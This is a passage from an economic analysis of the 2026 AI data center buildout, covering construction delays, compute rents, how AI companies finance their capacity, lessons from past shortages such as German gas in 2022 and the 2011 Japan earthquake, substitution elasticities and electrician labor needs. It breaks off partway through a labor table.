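The estimate then spread in altered forms. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, with 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction, and other outlets soon reported that half of the country's planned data centers faced delay or cancellation. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same range from a firm called Currence. Currence's counts of 777 projects, 190 gigawatts planned, 16 due and 5 under construction match Sightline's exactly, so its estimate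 is not independent.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject the figure. They say that satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone, and that many of the supposedly late projects never had financing, equipment orders or a realistic date. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the large companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that they lease. The firm sells a competing dataset, so it has an interest in discrediting this one, but it backs its criticism with named projects and public filings.

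Wang compares openings with what developers announced, so every unrealistic announcement adds to the measured delays. SemiAnalysis instead tracks changes in its own forecast, which already allows for long waits for power and equipment. That forecast would stay steady even if shortages were holding back a great deal of construction, as long as they were no worse than expected. Neither number measures how much capacity companies would have built without the shortages.

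Data center capacity could still grow rapidly even under the pessimistic estimate. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 is late, 8 gigawatts will still open that year, and if 30% is late, about 11 will. Nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, a record that a Sightline analyst expected 2026 to beat, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

In the second half of 2026, Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open in the next two years (reported in Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Morgan Stanley estimated in the same period that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity may open a year late, in 2029 (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*).

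The energy analytics firm Orennia calculated a much larger number: 191 gigawatts of planned American capacity that faced new risks after the November midterm elections. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that this capacity is concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The capacity is only at risk, and much of it may be as speculative as the projects that SemiAnalysis dismisses.

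CBRE measures construction rather than announcements. North America had nearly 6% less capacity under construction in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026). A lack of customers was not the reason, since only 1.4% of existing space was vacant. By the first half of 2026, construction had reached a record, and vacancy in the main markets was still 1.4% (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*).

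## How much AI companies can pay

If somebody can pay the higher price, scarce inputs make the buildout more expensive but don't limit it. The reason to think AI companies can pay is that a running data center's income is large compared with the cost of most scarce inputs. Their cash flow and debts make this less certain.

### What a gigawatt earns

Early in 2026, a gigawatt of computing capacity rented for about $10 billion to $13 billion a year. H100 prices give a similar figure. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs roughly 700,000 of them, which cost $9 billion to $15 billion a year at $1.40 to $2.40 per chip per hour. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), a second interview from later that year, Patel put the usual rent at $10 billion to $15 billion and said it was starting to rise.

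Capacity that a customer can use immediately costs far more. Patel says that SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers, has rented such capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt per year. Most developers cannot charge that much because they need a signed customer to borrow the money to build, so they agree on the rent long before the site opens. SpaceX built first and found customers afterward. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At $25 billion per gigawatt per year, that pays for about 600 megawatts. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 billion per gigawatt per year even at the end of 2027.

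AI companies accept such prices because they earn more from the computers than they pay in rent. Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 billion a year per gigawatt. That figure seems to cover only the computers that serve customers. He estimates that these make up about 40% of a leading AI company's total, and that research and training use the rest. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By Patel's count, the company began the year with less than 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. If it had around 4 in the third quarter, its annualized revenue was about $42 billion for each gigawatt that served customers, but only $17 billion for each gigawatt overall. Anthropic can therefore pay SpaceX's prices for some of its capacity, but not all.

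### The cost of a month's delay

At a rent of $10 billion to $13 billion a year, each month of delay costs the owner of a one-gigawatt site $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in income. At SpaceX's prices, the monthly loss is $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion.

The owner loses all of this rent only if the chips are already in the building, where they lose value whether or not they run. Otherwise, the owner collects much of the rent later. In the Carnegie Endowment model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, scaled up to a gigawatt, delay costs about $450 million a month, roughly half the lost rent.

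Even at the lower figure, it is worth paying a large premium for speed. Construction labor costs about $1.75 billion per gigawatt at Bernstein's prices. Doubling workers' pay would be worthwhile if the site opened two months sooner, or four months sooner at the lower figure. A power plant that costs an extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $2 billion per gigawatt, so it has to save between two and four and a half months to be worthwhile. On-site generators can easily save that much time where the grid connection takes years. Higher pay is less certain to save time, because electricians can work only as fast as the equipment arrives. And if every developer offers double pay to the same electricians, most sites will open no sooner.

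Anthropic already pays more to get compute sooner. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts. Rijo quotes its share prospectus as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has not disclosed the difference, but if the short-term price was double the multi-year price, the premium was $2.5 billion, or 15% of the quarter's revenue.

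### Rents for older chips

Chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones appear. But the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose 22% in a month, reaching $3.28 in early September 2026, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned to the old ones. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% on October 1.

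Measures of these rents differ a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual deals at $2.74 in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. Even $2.74 is almost double the $1.40 an hour that Patel calculates it costs to run an H100. A gigawatt of H100s rented out around the clock at $2.74 would bring in about $17 billion a year.

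A newer chip would do far more computation with the power and space that an H100 takes up. Customers pay these rents because they need capacity now and cannot get enough better chips. The rents also matter to a dispute about accounting. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that the large technology companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. A four-year-old chip that still rents for double its cost is evidence against his claim. But the shortage may be keeping rents high. If so, the old chips could lose their value quickly once new ones are plentiful.

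The shortage of AI compute may have begun to ease. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within weeks. A few weeks of falling rental rates do not show that the shortage is over, but they make the September prices a poor guide to what buyers will pay in 2027.

### Companies that pay from existing profits

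Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have paid for most of their data centers with money from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from the $209 billion Fitzgerald gives for the year before. In the third quarter, it was negative at every company but Microsoft. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chips for sale.

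These companies can still be profitable when their free cash flow is negative, because they pay for a server at once but spread its cost over about six years in their accounts. However, they can no longer cover higher input prices from spare cash. Fitzgerald thinks their combined capital spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. That increase is more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they will have to earn much more from operations or borrow. Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company can fund its plan.

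Lenders still charge these companies moderate rates. Patel says that Meta recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, and guesses that it would pay 8% because the returns on compute are so high. His firm uses a model to project that the whole industry will invest about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029, and borrow more than $5 trillion of it. He expects this borrowing to push up interest rates for other borrowers as well as for AI companies.

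Higher interest rates would add more to the cost of compute than many of the physical shortages do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. If the owner borrows all of it, a rate 2.5 percentage points higher would add $0.95 billion in the first year. Doubling the price of electricity would add about $0.6 billion.

Free cash flow also leaves out money that the companies have promised but not yet spent. Besides its $924 billion of purchase commitments, Google has $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have yet to begin. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Such contracts help companies secure scarce inputs, but make it harder for them to cut spending if their income is lower than expected.

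### Companies that pay from expected growth

Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to draw on, so they pay for compute with fast-growing revenue and money from investors who expect the growth to continue. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

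Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year before and well above the second quarter's $11.6 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blames short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. So one of the fastest-growing companies in the world could afford the premium for short-term compute, but paying it noticeably reduced its profits.

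Nolan also reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. This would cover its compute for almost four years at the third-quarter rate of spending. If spending keeps quadrupling, the money would last little more than a year, not counting revenue.

Anthropic's commitments are even larger, at $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. To recoup the money, Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

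Lenders have so far been willing to bet on that growth. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which investors arranged before revenue rose sharply.

Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Of that, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest and $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds.

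The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5%. Its lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests lenders still worry about construction delays.

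Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading AI companies. The $4.5 billion is the best evidence for this, because those investors accepted Anthropic's own risk at a rate it can easily afford. But Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt, so the deal reflects Broadcom's credit as much as Anthropic's. The trade outlet Forkast counts $71 billion of such lending for Anthropic's chips within two months. Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several AI companies through 2028. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would take close to $700 billion, and nobody knows whether investors would accept Broadcom's guarantee for that much.

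### Companies that get priced out

Smaller companies say they have a much harder time raising money. According to an article in The Information, which draws on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, the main bottleneck is capital rather than compute. These three companies rent out GPUs and have to raise the money for a site long before it earns anything. This fits with Epoch AI's finding, because a smaller cloud company can usually borrow once a strong customer has signed, on terms that depend on the credit of whoever guarantees the rent.

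The companies that rent from them have even less protection. Nebius's price rise applies to on-demand rental, which customers use when they can't commit to several years. Patel notes that at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, almost anyone can make money by renting a server, running a free Chinese model such as Kimi on it and selling the output. At SpaceX's prices, few companies without their own leading model could do so.

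Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. To get 70% or more in 2028, they would have to pay $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Google, Amazon and Meta might also refuse to sell them that much compute. If the two companies outbid everyone, the world might still build the same amount of compute, but start-ups and universities would get less of it. When Patel says that AI companies can pay, he means those that earn the most from each chip.

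### What each supplier's margin leaves for the others

A data center pays all its suppliers from the same income. Suppose a developer has signed a contract at $13 billion a year for a gigawatt that costs $8.5 billion a year to provide, as in Epoch AI's cost model. The developer can spend up to $4.5 billion a year on premiums before the site loses money. The table applies some price increases to that site's cost shares.

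| Price increase | Extra cost per year | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Construction labor doubles | $0.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Electricity doubles | $0.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment and building materials rise 50% | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Servers, chips and networking rise 50% | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| All four together | $4.5 billion | almost nothing |

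The developer can easily afford any one of the first three increases, but a rise of about 80% in the price of the computing hardware would use up the whole $4.5 billion. At a rent of $10 billion, a rise of 27% would be enough. Higher prices from Nvidia and the memory makers leave a developer with less to offer electricians or turbine makers.

Patel expects suppliers to keep testing how much they can charge. If Anthropic will pay SpaceX $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia has reason to charge SpaceX more, and the memory makers then have reason to charge Nvidia more. The increases spread slowly because long contracts fix many prices. Memory makers have raised their prices quickly, but TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, has raised its prices very slowly.

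Developers with new sites can pass higher costs on to AI companies, as long as those companies' revenue per gigawatt keeps growing. Patel thinks this revenue could reach $70 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt by the end of 2027, but only if the companies have the best models and can release them. He says safety concerns and regulation have already kept some of the best models off the market, which lowers what their makers can pay for compute.

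### Whether the money will last

People who call the buildout a bubble argue that its buyers are spending money they haven't yet earned. Investors provide the money because they expect enormous revenue, and suppliers help finance their own customers. Broadcom guarantees debt that customers use to buy its products, and Forkast puts Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI through similar financing at $600 billion. If AI revenue disappoints, the customers and their guarantors will run into trouble at the same time. One warning sign is that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Another is that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million.

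PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth at least 70% less.

Revenue has so far kept pace with very high expectations. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever has. PitchBook estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%, which is within the required range. From its third-quarter level, Anthropic would need to grow by 50% to 60% a year to meet the revenue target, and it grew by nearly that much in the third quarter alone.

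By a rough calculation using Epoch AI's yearly charges for servers and buildings, the roughly $730 billion that the four largest companies are spending in 2026 has to earn about $140 billion a year to pay for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in a little under $110 billion a year at their latest rates, and they also have to cover staff and other costs. The four companies earn money from their own AI products too, and part of their spending isn't for AI, so the 2026 investment could pay off with fairly modest revenue growth. But they will spend even more in 2027, and revenue will have to keep rising quickly to cover that as well.

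Even if the AI buildout is a bubble, AI companies can pay high premiums for electricians and other scarce inputs while it lasts, whether the money comes from advertising profits or optimistic lenders. But the money could run out before a new turbine factory opens. Many of the shortages would then ease because demand had fallen, and finance would become the limit on how much compute gets built.

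## What earlier shortages show about substitution and supply

Whether a shortage stops the buildout or only makes it more expensive depends largely on how readily builders can replace the scarce input (σ) and how much more of it suppliers provide at a higher price (ε). Nobody has measured either for data centers, but shortages in other industries give some idea of both.

### Germany without Russian gas

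At the start of 2022, Germany bought about half of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing gas by ship. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast what would happen if the Russian gas stopped. Other suppliers would replace a little of it and power stations would save more by burning coal, leaving households, services and industry with 30% less gas.

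The forecast depended on how easily these users could replace gas. Earlier studies put σ at 0.2 to 0.4 for households in the short run, and at up to 0.5 for industrial heating. To be cautious, Bachmann and colleagues assumed 0.1, which implied that a 30% cut in gas would reduce GDP by 2.2%. A more detailed model, covering 30 industries in 40 countries, put the loss at well under 1%. The published forecast was a loss of 0.5% to 3%.

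German industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12% of GDP. Industry feared that the damage would spread along supply chains, because without gas there would be no glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on the economists' models.

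Both sides knew how much gas Germany used but disagreed about σ. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows why small differences in σ matter. It models the German economy as a single producer that spends 1% of its costs on gas and loses 20% of its gas supply. Output falls by 20% if σ is zero, 2.7% if σ is 0.05, and 0.2% if σ is 1. The cost share also matters, but only when some substitution is possible. If gas is 2% of costs, the loss rises to 4.5% at a σ of 0.05 but remains 20% at a σ of zero.

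Russia began cutting gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20%, but the rest of industry produced only slightly less than before.

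BASF shows how this was possible. It made much less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, at its main German site and more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. BASF's managers were right that σ was close to zero within an ammonia plant, which can't run without gas. But their customers could use ammonia made anywhere. Moll and colleagues argue that industry leaders mistakenly judged the whole economy by single production processes.

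Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. The shortage was also milder than they had modeled. Extra imports, mainly from Norway and by ship, came to 33% of normal consumption, and users had to cut their gas use by 20% rather than 30%. GDP growth also doesn't show how the economy would have done with Russian gas. Still, the predictions of a 12% loss were clearly wrong, because they could be right only if Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12%.

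The outcome also allows a rough estimate of σ. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4%, although Germans used a fifth less, so its price relative to everything else must have risen about fivefold. A 20% cut in use after a fivefold price rise implies a σ of roughly 0.14, a little above the cautious assumption. The true figure may be higher, because many households had contracts that delayed the price rise, or lower, because public appeals to save gas may also have reduced use.

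The German chemical industry, which lost almost a fifth of its output, is a closer comparison for AI companies than German GDP because they are also a single industry. But chemical makers cut back because they could not afford gas at the new price, while AI companies can outbid most other users of the inputs they need. European buyers did this when they paid extremely high prices for gas shipments that had been headed to other countries.

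The German result also depended on prices. Hassan (2023) points out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such forecasts assume that policy preserves price signals. Germany mostly preserved them by giving households and firms a credit based on their past gas use while charging them the market price for every unit they burned, so they still had good reason to save. Developers waiting for a grid connection at a regulated price get no comparable signal, and neither do those who hold more connection capacity than they need.

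### American factories without Japanese parts

The earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan on March 11, 2011, closed ports, factories and power stations. Japanese manufacturing output fell by roughly 15 percentage points in a month and did not return to its trend until July. Factories in the United States that relied on Japanese parts ran short of them. Because this shortage had nothing to do with American demand, it is unusually good evidence on short-run substitution.

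Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used confidential census and customs records to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Japanese goods made up nearly 22% of these subsidiaries' input costs, compared with about 1% at other firms. The researchers compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. No monthly output data exist for individual firms, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

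Output fell by about the same percentage as imported inputs, as happens when firms cannot substitute other inputs (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of zero). Exports to Canada and Mexico, an indirect measure of output, were 53% below their earlier level at the low point in May. The car industry publishes monthly production figures, which show output at Japanese-owned plants 59% below its earlier level. Recovery took about six months.

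Boehm and colleagues then estimated σ, the ease with which one input can replace another. At the Japanese-owned firms, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere. It was only 0.03 between materials and the firm's own labor and machinery, so extra workers were almost no help when parts were missing. Other firms that bought from Japan could change suppliers more easily, and their σ between materials was about 0.4 to 0.6. Boehm and colleagues think the Japanese-owned firms had more trouble switching because they bought highly specialized parts from their own parent companies.

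These estimates apply to a short, unexpected interruption. A carmaker that expects parts deliveries to resume within months has no reason to redesign the car. Boehm and colleagues warn that σ depends on how long a shortage lasts and what kind it is. They also had no monthly figures for materials bought within the United States, so they estimated them from each firm's imports and a 2007 census.

A data center already under construction is in much the same position as the car plants. Its engineers have fixed the design, the other equipment is on order, and more electricians can't make up for missing switchgear. A developer who learns two years ahead that switchgear will be late has many more options, such as a different voltage, another manufacturer or a site with equipment already in place. The Japanese disaster is therefore a much better guide to delays at particular sites than to how much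 the industry can build over several years. Even in 2011, total American manufacturing output fell by only about one percentage point.

### War orders larger than the economy

Buyers in Germany and at the car plants were short of one kind of input, but in 1942 the American government ordered more weapons than the whole economy could make. Robert Nathan headed the planning committee of the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the committee's research staff. At the committee's first meeting, on February 20, Nathan reported that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board*, 1946).

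In December the plans for 1942 totaled $35 billion, which was feasible. By February, new programs for ships, factories and aid to allies had raised the total to $47 billion, almost a fifth more than Nathan thought possible. The chairman of the War Production Board decided to aim for $47 billion anyway.

By summer the government had enough money but was short of almost everything else. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war administration, describes scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closing briefly because materials had run out. The armed services had given top priority to so many orders that the ratings no longer determined who should get the steel. In such a program, factories risk finishing most of each weapon but lacking the last part. HistoryNet cites aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

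Kuznets and Nathan used the new national accounts to estimate how much more the United States could produce if everyone available went to work. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) describes how they used these accounts to argue that the first war plans were infeasible. Their September 1942 report infuriated General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply program, and started the feasibility dispute. After two weeks the military agreed to keep its goals close to the economy's maximum output. Both sides also agreed on a Controlled Materials Plan, which matched the supply of key metals to the orders that needed them. Edelstein finds that the analysis affected war spending in 1942 and 1943.

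This is the clearest case of a limit that no amount of spending could remove. But the $47 billion the government had scheduled for 1942 was more than 40% of national income, whereas AI data centers, hardware and networking take 1.4% of American GDP. A buyer as small as the AI industry can get more workers and materials by taking them from the rest of the economy. The wartime government had already taken most of what civilians could spare. Edelstein notes that civilians' standard of living remained a constraint on war planning until the end, so the limit was partly a decision about how much they should give up.

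The limit also rose quickly. Nathan thought the country could produce 50% more for the war in 1943 than in 1942, as new plants opened and more people worked in them.

The unfinished weapons are the more useful comparison for data centers. If developers start more sites than the available transformers can serve, they spread the transformers and installation crews across too many sites, and fewer may open on time than if they had started fewer. Wartime planners could cancel some orders so that others could be completed, but no one has that authority over competing AI developers. Suppliers who demand large deposits do drive away some of the weaker projects.

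### Australia's gas export plants

A peacetime boom is a better test of what private companies do when they have money but too few workers. Between 2009 and 2012, energy companies committed to building seven plants in Australia to liquefy natural gas for export. The plants cost around $200 billion in total, and the companies sold most of the output in advance under long-term contracts. Three of the plants went up side by side on Curtis Island, off the Queensland coast, and all seven needed the same kinds of engineers, welders and electricians at about the same time.

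Costs rose sharply. Chevron expected the largest project, Gorgon, to cost US$37 billion and start exporting in 2014. It cost US$54 billion, 46% more, and shipped its first cargo in March 2016. Chevron blamed expensive labor, low productivity, bad weather and a strong Australian dollar. It had already tried to limit the number of workers on site by ordering large prefabricated sections from yards in Asia.

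All seven plants nevertheless opened, the last of them in 2019, and Australia's export capacity rose from less than 25 million tonnes a year to more than 85 million. Companies that had already spent billions chose to pay the extra cost and finish. High prices did stop some projects that were still being planned, so the plants under construction don't show the full effect of the higher costs. In 2013 Woodside, an Australian energy company, dropped its plan for a plant at James Price Point in Western Australia because it would have cost too much.

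The same may be true of data centers. If everything at a one-gigawatt site except the computing hardware cost 46% more than planned, that would add about $7 billion at Bernstein's prices, or 19% of the total. A two-year delay would cost the owner more, about $11 billion at the $450 million a month implied by the Carnegie Endowment model.

Gas plants are probably harder to build than data centers. Gorgon is on a remote island with a nature reserve and took more than six years to build. Data center developers can choose among many sites and finish a data center in about two years, so they can learn from early mistakes sooner. But they face the same risk that prices will fall before they start selling. Most of the Australian gas contracts were tied to oil prices, which fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015, when only one of the seven plants had started exporting.

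### What economists have measured

The four cases suggest that substitution is very difficult for a few months and much easier over several years. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar rule in chemistry. Moll and colleagues give the example of a furnace for melting glass. Its owner probably can't switch it from gas to oil overnight but could with enough time, as one German firm did.

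Energy use follows the same pattern. *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2017) averaged the results of several hundred studies and found that when the price of energy rises by 1%, people use about 0.2% less in the short run and 0.6% less in the long run. Energy is a small part of most buyers' costs, so by the derived-demand formula these figures are close to σ, the elasticity of substitution.

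The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. Chirinko's survey of the American evidence, *σ: The long and short of it* (2008), put σ at 0.4 to 0.6. *Measuring capital-labor substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 3,000 estimates, which averaged 0.9. Correcting for weak methods and selective publication lowered the figure to 0.3.

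Boehm and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between intermediate inputs, the materials and parts that firms buy from one another, is between 0.2 and about 0.6 over six months. Economists who model trade usually assume 1 or more. Both figures may be right for their purpose, because trade models often describe longer periods and whole industries, in which buyers can change suppliers and customers can change products.

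These numbers are all hard to measure. When demand for electricians rises, their wages and employment rise together, and a careless researcher would conclude that higher wages don't discourage hiring. Studying disasters avoids this problem because they reduce supply for reasons unrelated to demand, but they usually end before firms can adapt. Over ten years, technology also changes, so if builders use fewer electricians per megawatt, the reason may be high wages or better equipment.

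Queues also make it harder to judge how much damage a shortage does. Moll and colleagues use a rule of thumb that multiplies the percentage fall in the input by the average of its shares of spending before and after the shortage. In one example, gas use falls by 30% and gas goes from 1.2% of German spending to 4.8%, which gives a loss of about 1%. By this rule, a shortage can do great harm only if the input ends up taking a large share of spending. The rule works when the price rises until demand falls to match supply. Where buyers wait in line instead, the price may hardly move, and the rule can make a serious shortage look harmless.

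### Values for one, three and ten years

For a data center with a finished design, σ is close to zero for most equipment. Across the industry, 0.05 to 0.2 is a reasonable range over one year. This range falls between the 0.03 at factories that had workers but no parts and the 0.2 in short-run studies of energy, and it includes the rough German figure of 0.14. The higher values for firms that found other suppliers after the Japanese earthquake apply when only one source has failed, so they are too high for an input that is short everywhere.

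Over three years, developers can design new sites around the shortage, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 to 0.5 is defensible. Little direct evidence covers a period of this length, so the range is based mostly on estimates for labor and capital and on the gap between short-run and long-run energy use. Over ten years, those studies of labor, capital and energy support about 0.6. A range of 0.5 to 1 allows for equipment that nobody sells yet, but its upper end is a guess.

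The next table applies these values to an input that makes up 5% of the cost of a data center, about the same share as transformers. It uses the same kind of calculation as Moll and colleagues use for gas. It assumes builders have everything else they planned for, but 20% or 50% less of this input than they wanted. If demand doubles and supply doesn't grow, the shortfall is 50%.

| Situation | σ | Capacity lost if the input is 20% short | Capacity lost if it is 50% short |
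|---|---|---|---|
| One site, design already fixed | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Whole industry, one year | 0.05–0.2 | 2–8% | 13–41% |
| Whole industry, three years | 0.3–0.5 | about 1% | 5–8% |
| Whole industry, ten years | 0.5–1 | about 1% | 3–5% |

A little substitution was enough for Germany because it had to save only a fifth of its gas, but it helps much less when an industry can get only half of what it wants. With a σ of 0.05, a 50% shortfall reduces planned capacity by 41%, almost as much as if no substitution were possible. A fast-growing buildout can therefore face a hard limit within a year even when engineers know several workarounds, because they can't use them on enough sites in time.

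Over three years the loss is much smaller, but limiting it is expensive. At a σ of 0.3, a 50% shortfall makes the input ten times as expensive relative to the others, and compute about 30% more expensive. Some customers would refuse to pay that, so the buildout would shrink by more than the table shows. Suppliers would also produce more over three years, which would reduce both the shortfall and the price.

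The ranges are averages over many kinds of input. Builders can replace a gas turbine with engines or fuel cells much more easily than they can replace a transformer with anything else. For inputs with close alternatives, such as gas turbines, σ may be well above 1 within a few years.

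## Electricians and other construction trades

Construction labor makes up only about 5% of the cost of building a data center, but builders have more trouble hiring electricians than workers in any other trade. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electrical talent the biggest problem slowing the company's data center expansion in the United States, according to Fortune (2026).

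### How many workers a gigawatt takes

The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene had a workforce of more than 5,000. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, scale this up proportionally to 100 gigawatts and get 417,000 workers. They call the calculation naive and expect builders to become more efficient. Still, the number looks alarming next to the roughly 800,000 electricians in the United States.

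The comparison is misleading, partly because most people on a building site are not electricians. The 5,000 is also a headcount at one moment, and crews finish one site and move to the next, so developers would need 417,000 people only if they built all 100 gigawatts at once.

A better measure is the person-year, which is one person working for a year. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes that each megawatt of data center takes 5 person-years of work on site. Abilene would then take 6,000 person-years, or an average of 3,000 workers over two years, about as many as Epoch AI counted there in July 2025. At the same rate, 100 gigawatts would take 500,000 person-years. Spread evenly over five years, that work would need 100,000 workers at a time, a quarter of the extrapolated number.

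That pace is 20 gigawatts a year, roughly what Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026. If he is right, most of these workers are already on the job, and the industry will need more only if it builds faster.

CSIS assigns electricians about 0.9 of the 5 person-years needed per megawatt. This is probably too low, because CSIS took its mix of trades from nonresidential building in general, and a data center needs much more wiring than an office or a school. If electricians do half the work, in line with Construction Executive's estimate of the electrical share, each megawatt takes 2.5 electrician-years.

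The extrapolation from Abilene also leaves out most of the work on power supply. CSIS assumes 6 person-years for each megawatt of new generation, so a power plant takes more labor than the data center it supplies. The table shows the labor that would be needed to build 20 gigawatts of data centers a year and an equal amount of new generation.

| Work | Person-years per megawatt | Workers at a time | Share of the US workforce |
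|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, all trades | 5 | 100,000 | about 1% of construction workers |
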